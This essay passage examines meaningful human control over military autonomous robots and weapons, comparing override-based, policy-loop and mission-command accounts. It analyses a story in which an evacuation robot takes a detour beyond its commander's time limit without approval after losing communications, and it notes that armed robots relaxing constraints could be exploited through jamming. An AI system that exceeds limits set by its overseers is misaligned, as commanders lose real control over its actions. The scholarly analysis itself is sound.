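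In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) write that existing definitions of meaningful human control tend to share four requirements. Operators must have training and clear information, they must have a way to intervene and enough time to use it, the system must behave predictably and reliably, and there must be a framework for accountability from design to disposal. The power to intervene is therefore usually one requirement among several.

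*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that having the power to intervene is also not enough. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but doesn't control anything important. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but little information that could have shown them they should.

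Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead propose two conditions, neither of which mentions an override. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The "tracing" condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understood what it could do and the moral significance of using it.

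The explosive robot approaching the dugout in July 2025 shows how an override can still matter. The Russians' surrender was a reason to stop the attack. An autonomous robot that could not recognise a surrender would fail the tracking condition by itself, but could meet it together with an operator who can see the dugout and halt the robot.

### The off-the-loop argument

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. If control had to last until impact, he says, anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery would all be morally suspect, as would the automatic defences that protect ships and vehicles from missiles. He thinks some definitions of meaningful human control amount to a disguised ban on autonomous weapons.

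Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He argues that people need to be in the policy loop. For example, an anti-tank robot might detect targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations, and be able to distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander can keep it away from building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using heavy machinery. If soft ground muffles the vibrations, the commander can switch that sensor off so that the robot does not reject real tanks. Hardware also limits the robot, since one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.

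Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if the people who deploy it understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, because it then carries out what they have decided. He contrasts this with "will-offloading", in which people let a machine decide for them. His main example is software that recommends targets. An analyst who approves every recommendation without thinking has the final say over each strike, but has less control than a commander who plans a mission carefully and then loses contact with the robot.

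This usefully corrects the idea that more buttons mean more control. But the commander can offload decisions too. A commander who accepts a robot's default settings, or a mission plan drafted by software, may have decided very little before the robot leaves.

Wood rejects the tracking condition with the example of an office thermostat. It keeps the room at the temperature he sets, but has no information about a visiting colleague who will fall ill if the room is too cold. If he forgets to turn it up, he has failed his colleague, but the thermostat was under his control throughout. Similarly, he says someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it criminally.

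These examples show that control in Wood's sense identifies who should answer for a weapon but does not make its use acceptable. He argues only that lack of control is not a reason to forbid such weapons, and he accepts that other moral and legal objections may still apply. The thermostat example also leaves the harder problem unsolved. If the colleague arrives unexpectedly after Wood has set the temperature, the obvious remedy is to let Wood change the setting.

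Deveraux reaches a similar conclusion from military practice. He argues that people always control autonomous weapons because people design them, assign their missions and decide where and when to use them. Instead of a power to intervene, he proposes trained and certified staff, clear authority to launch, restrictions for each mission and an investigation when something goes wrong. One restriction would limit how long a weapon may operate without human contact.

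Two US weapons suggest that the comparison with older weapons stops working when a weapon searches a large area for a long time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US artillery fired shells that each released two submunitions. Each submunition searched an area about 150 metres across for armoured vehicles, and together they destroyed nearly 50 enemy vehicles. The United States also tested the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a flying weapon that could search a much larger area for its own targets, but never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, attributes this to the risk of unintended attacks, which grew with the size of the search area and the length of the mission.

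### Why a robot is harder to predict than a shell

Shells and grenades are unpredictable too. Wood notes that the thrower controls a grenade even though nobody knows where each fragment will go. But armies can measure how far fragments fly and keep people outside that distance. A robot that mistakes a bulldozer for a tank may do so several kilometres from where anyone expected danger, and the mistake may depend on the light, the mud on the bulldozer or the angle of its blade.

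Even the designers may not foresee such a mistake. Matthias points out that engineers can test what a neural network does with particular inputs, but they cannot look inside it for a list of what it has learned or failed to learn.

Matthias goes further for machines that keep learning while they work. In another Mars example, a vehicle stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and records how difficult each stretch was. It falls into a hole because the ground there looked like ground it had crossed safely. The operator did not command this, and the programmer could not have known what the vehicle would learn on Mars. Some learning methods also work by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they improve.

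Wood avoids this problem by assuming that a weapon does not learn during its mission. He thinks weapons that do probably should not be deployed. The French ethics committee's recommendation that robots learn only offline would also exclude them.

A robot with fixed software is still harder to predict than a shell if it travels through varied surroundings. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a tank, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 10 percent if it passes 20 civilian vehicles and about 63 percent if it passes 200. Limiting where and how long the robot operates is therefore a real form of control, as Wood says, but it also makes the robot less useful. A commander who sends it to search a wide area for hours has more reason to want a way to stop it.

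### Meaningful human command

Adam Hepworth, Zena Assaad, Austin Wyatt and Hussein Abbass want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced that term in 2023. She proposed that commanders write advance instructions for autonomous systems, much as patients do for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, with a machine as the subordinate.

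Some argue that constant supervision of military robots suits neither war nor the way armies assign responsibility, because it slows decisions and gives the enemy a communications link to attack. Armies already hold commanders responsible for subordinates whom they do not supervise minute by minute, and proponents would extend this arrangement to machines. They say this requires more autonomous robots, designers who follow ethical principles, and good two-way communication between commander and robot. Much of that communication can take place before departure, when the robot repeats its orders back and the commander can correct misunderstandings.

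Applying mission command to robots is controversial because it is a philosophy for human beings. Small Wars Journal's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* presents a 2020 paper by Robert Bunker, who describes mission command as meant solely for humans commanding humans. Machines do not feel fear or camaraderie or understand honour. Bunker nevertheless assessed the principles of mission command one by one, and Hepworth and colleagues revised his assessment.

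| Principle | What it means among soldiers | Suits machines? Bunker, 2020 | Suits machines? Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate rely on each other | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Both see the problem and its risks the same way | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense |
| Commander's intent | The purpose, method and desired result | Yes and no | Yes |
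| Mission orders | Orders that state the result and leave open how to achieve it | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Acting independently within the commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Weighing risks and acting decisively | Yes | Yes |

Bunker also answered yes for competence, which the later assessment leaves out.

The two assessments agree that a commander can have confidence in a robot, but that the robot does not trust the commander. Hepworth and colleagues warn that soldiers may forget this. They imagine a supply robot that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere because of a software quirk, and soldiers who mistake this for affection.

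Answering "yes" for risk acceptance seems too generous, because a robot can calculate that a route carries a 10 percent chance of attack, but the commander has to decide whether that is acceptable, and the passenger bears the risk. The other revisions rest partly on recent research and partly on a story the four authors wrote. The story illustrates what they mean by meaningful human command, but it is not evidence that a real robot could do what the robot in the story does.

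### The evacuation robot's detour

In the story, a soldier lies unconscious and needs surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander sends a ground robot. The robot presents three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a slow, steep one with good concealment. The commander chooses the route under the trees and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the expected travel time, the robot must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

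Dry ground throws up more dust than expected, so the robot slows down. This adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey, and the commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best way around it adds 7 percent. The robot sends a message, but it is in a communications dead zone and the message does not get through. The robot takes the detour without waiting. Partway through the detour, the message reaches the commander, who approves it, and the soldier arrives at the hospital.

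The detour exceeds the limit only slightly. If the trip normally takes an hour, the limit allows 3 extra minutes and the detour adds 4 minutes and 12 seconds. Waiting at the tree could have been far worse for the soldier. Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as good mission command, the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate.

Whether the approval counts as control depends on what would have happened if the commander had refused. A refusal could not have changed the part of the detour that the robot had already driven, where a mine could have destroyed it before the commander had a chance to refuse. For the rest of the detour, the commander could intervene again and could have ordered the robot back. But this would have returned it to the fallen tree, so approval was probably the only sensible answer by then.

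The approval made it clear that the commander accepted responsibility for the detour. That is useful for an investigation, but accepting responsibility is different from having control. Such approvals can even weaken control over later missions if crews learn that commanders approve every broken limit that turns out well.

The commander had the best chance to exercise control when giving the original order. The order required the robot to notify the commander about a long detour, but did not specify whether it had to wait for an answer or what to do if the message failed. On one reading, the robot did not disobey, since it tried to notify the commander. The commander could have removed the doubt by adding, "If you cannot reach me within a minute, take the quickest covered route, up to 15 percent longer." That would have authorised the detour in advance, so the later message would only have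 been a report.

The story is much less reassuring as a model for weapons. In the dead zone, the robot relaxes some of the commander's constraints to serve the overall purpose. If an armed robot did this, an enemy could loosen its limits by jamming its link. Deveraux interprets US policy as requiring instead that a weapon that cannot finish its mission within its limits must get new guidance from a person or, if it can't get any, return or destroy itself. That would be a terrible rule for a robot carrying a wounded passenger. Hepworth and colleagues propose meaningful human command for all military AI, but a purpose such as "save this soldier" gives a robot much safer guidance than "destroy the enemy's command posts".

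### The empowerment paradox

In an army, several levels of superiors might have access to the same controls, whereas the argument so far has assumed one commander with a good reason to take over. Robots empower their operators by letting them do more from a safer place. But if leaders can take control from the robot at any moment, they can also take it from the operator, who then loses all of that power. Safety researchers who commented on De Boisboissel's proposals call this the "empowerment paradox."

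An override meant to prevent accidents can cause one when the person who uses it outranks the operator but knows less about the situation. For example, a general at headquarters might take control of a robot and steer it back towards a mine that its operator was avoiding.

The same researchers suspect that Japan's prime minister and the managers of Tepco, which owned the Fukushima nuclear plant, would have pushed aside the plant's director, Masao Yoshida, and made major mistakes if they had been able to control the plant remotely during the 2011 accident. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible, since Yoshida kept pumping seawater into a damaged reactor after Tepco had told him to stop.

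Deveraux warns that if only the highest officials can authorize the launch of autonomous weapons, a tactical tool becomes a strategic one that units will rarely be able to use. An override at headquarters could have a similar effect on robots already in the field, because operators who expect interference may wait for instructions instead of acting.

Taking over can also blur responsibility, which the power to intervene was supposed to protect. If the general steers for two minutes and hands the robot back just before it hits a mine, the general and the operator can blame each other. The unit needs a record of who had control at each moment and the reason for each transfer.

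### Protecting some of the operator's decisions

The safety researchers propose giving operators some decisions that no superior may override. Some professionals, such as airline captains, already have this kind of protection. A captain has the final say over the safe operation of the aircraft, even if the airline's managers disagree. Superiors might still be technically able to seize a robot's controls, but they would break a rule by doing so and would face serious consequences if the mission then failed.

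An army could not protect every decision in this way. A superior may know that a ceasefire has begun or that friendly troops have entered the target area, while the operator sees only the robot's video. In such cases the robot has to accept a counter-order, as De Boisboissel demands.

One solution is to set different override rules for different decisions. The operator could have the final say on steering and on refusing to fire, while any superior in the chain of command could still call off an attack. A superior who thought the route was wrong could order a change but not take the controls. If both the operator and the link to the operator's station were out of action, a named deputy could take over.

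This gives up part of the demand that leaders be able to take back control at any time, but keeps the part that matters most for preventing unlawful attacks. But sometimes the operator will be wrong and the general right, and the robot will be lost while they talk. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on which of them is wrong more often, and there is little evidence about that from military robots.

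### What the sides disagree about

Ramos, Deveraux and De Boisboissel all hold people responsible for what autonomous weapons do, and they agree on more cases than their general principles suggest. De Boisboissel accepts lethal autonomous weapons against saturation attacks, Ramos is open to them in the air and at sea, and Deveraux expects the first ones to stay far from civilians and friendly troops. Wood would limit their missions in time and space. None of the four defends sending a robot that keeps learning during its mission into an inhabited town for a month. The hard cases are ground missions that last for hours near people, with an unreliable communications link.

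Part of the disagreement about those cases is moral and cannot be settled by experiment. If responsibility only means that somebody must answer for what happened, careful planning and a good investigation may be enough. But if commanders also have a duty to respond to new facts, one who cannot reach the robot fails at part of the job, or at least needs a strong reason for accepting that risk.

Experiments could test how well commanders predict what their robots will do. Before a trial, commanders could write down how they expect a robot to behave at an unfamiliar site, including which objects it will treat as targets. Researchers could then compare the predictions with the results and repeat the trial over longer periods and larger areas. If the predictions stay accurate for six hours, Wood's argument applies to six-hour missions. If they become unreliable after 20 minutes, a commander has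 little basis for claiming that the robot is still carrying out their decision after an hour.

It also matters how often intervention helps. The evidence on takeovers suggests that people often notice too late or lack the information to choose well. Logs of successful missions alone cannot show whether interventions prevent more accidents than they cause, so armies could record every intervention, who made it, and what the robot would probably have done otherwise. If operators prevent many more accidents than they cause, while distant superiors do the reverse, this would support both an override and protection for the operator.

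DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute in Hawaii, points out that fear, memory and time pressure have always made human decisions in war hard to reconstruct. A machine can record what information it used and which options it rejected, and investigators can use the record to hold a commander to account. This could make a robot's mistake easier to investigate than Ramos's firefight, but the record may be lost if the robot explodes or burns while out of contact.

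The worry about a responsibility gap becomes weaker, even for robots that nobody could stop, if investigators can regularly identify a person who could have foreseen the harm and chosen differently, but stronger if they keep finding that everyone followed the rules and nobody could have known. The comparison should include cases in which people could intervene. A human crew authorised the shot at the Tornado, and the British inquiry still found eight contributing factors.
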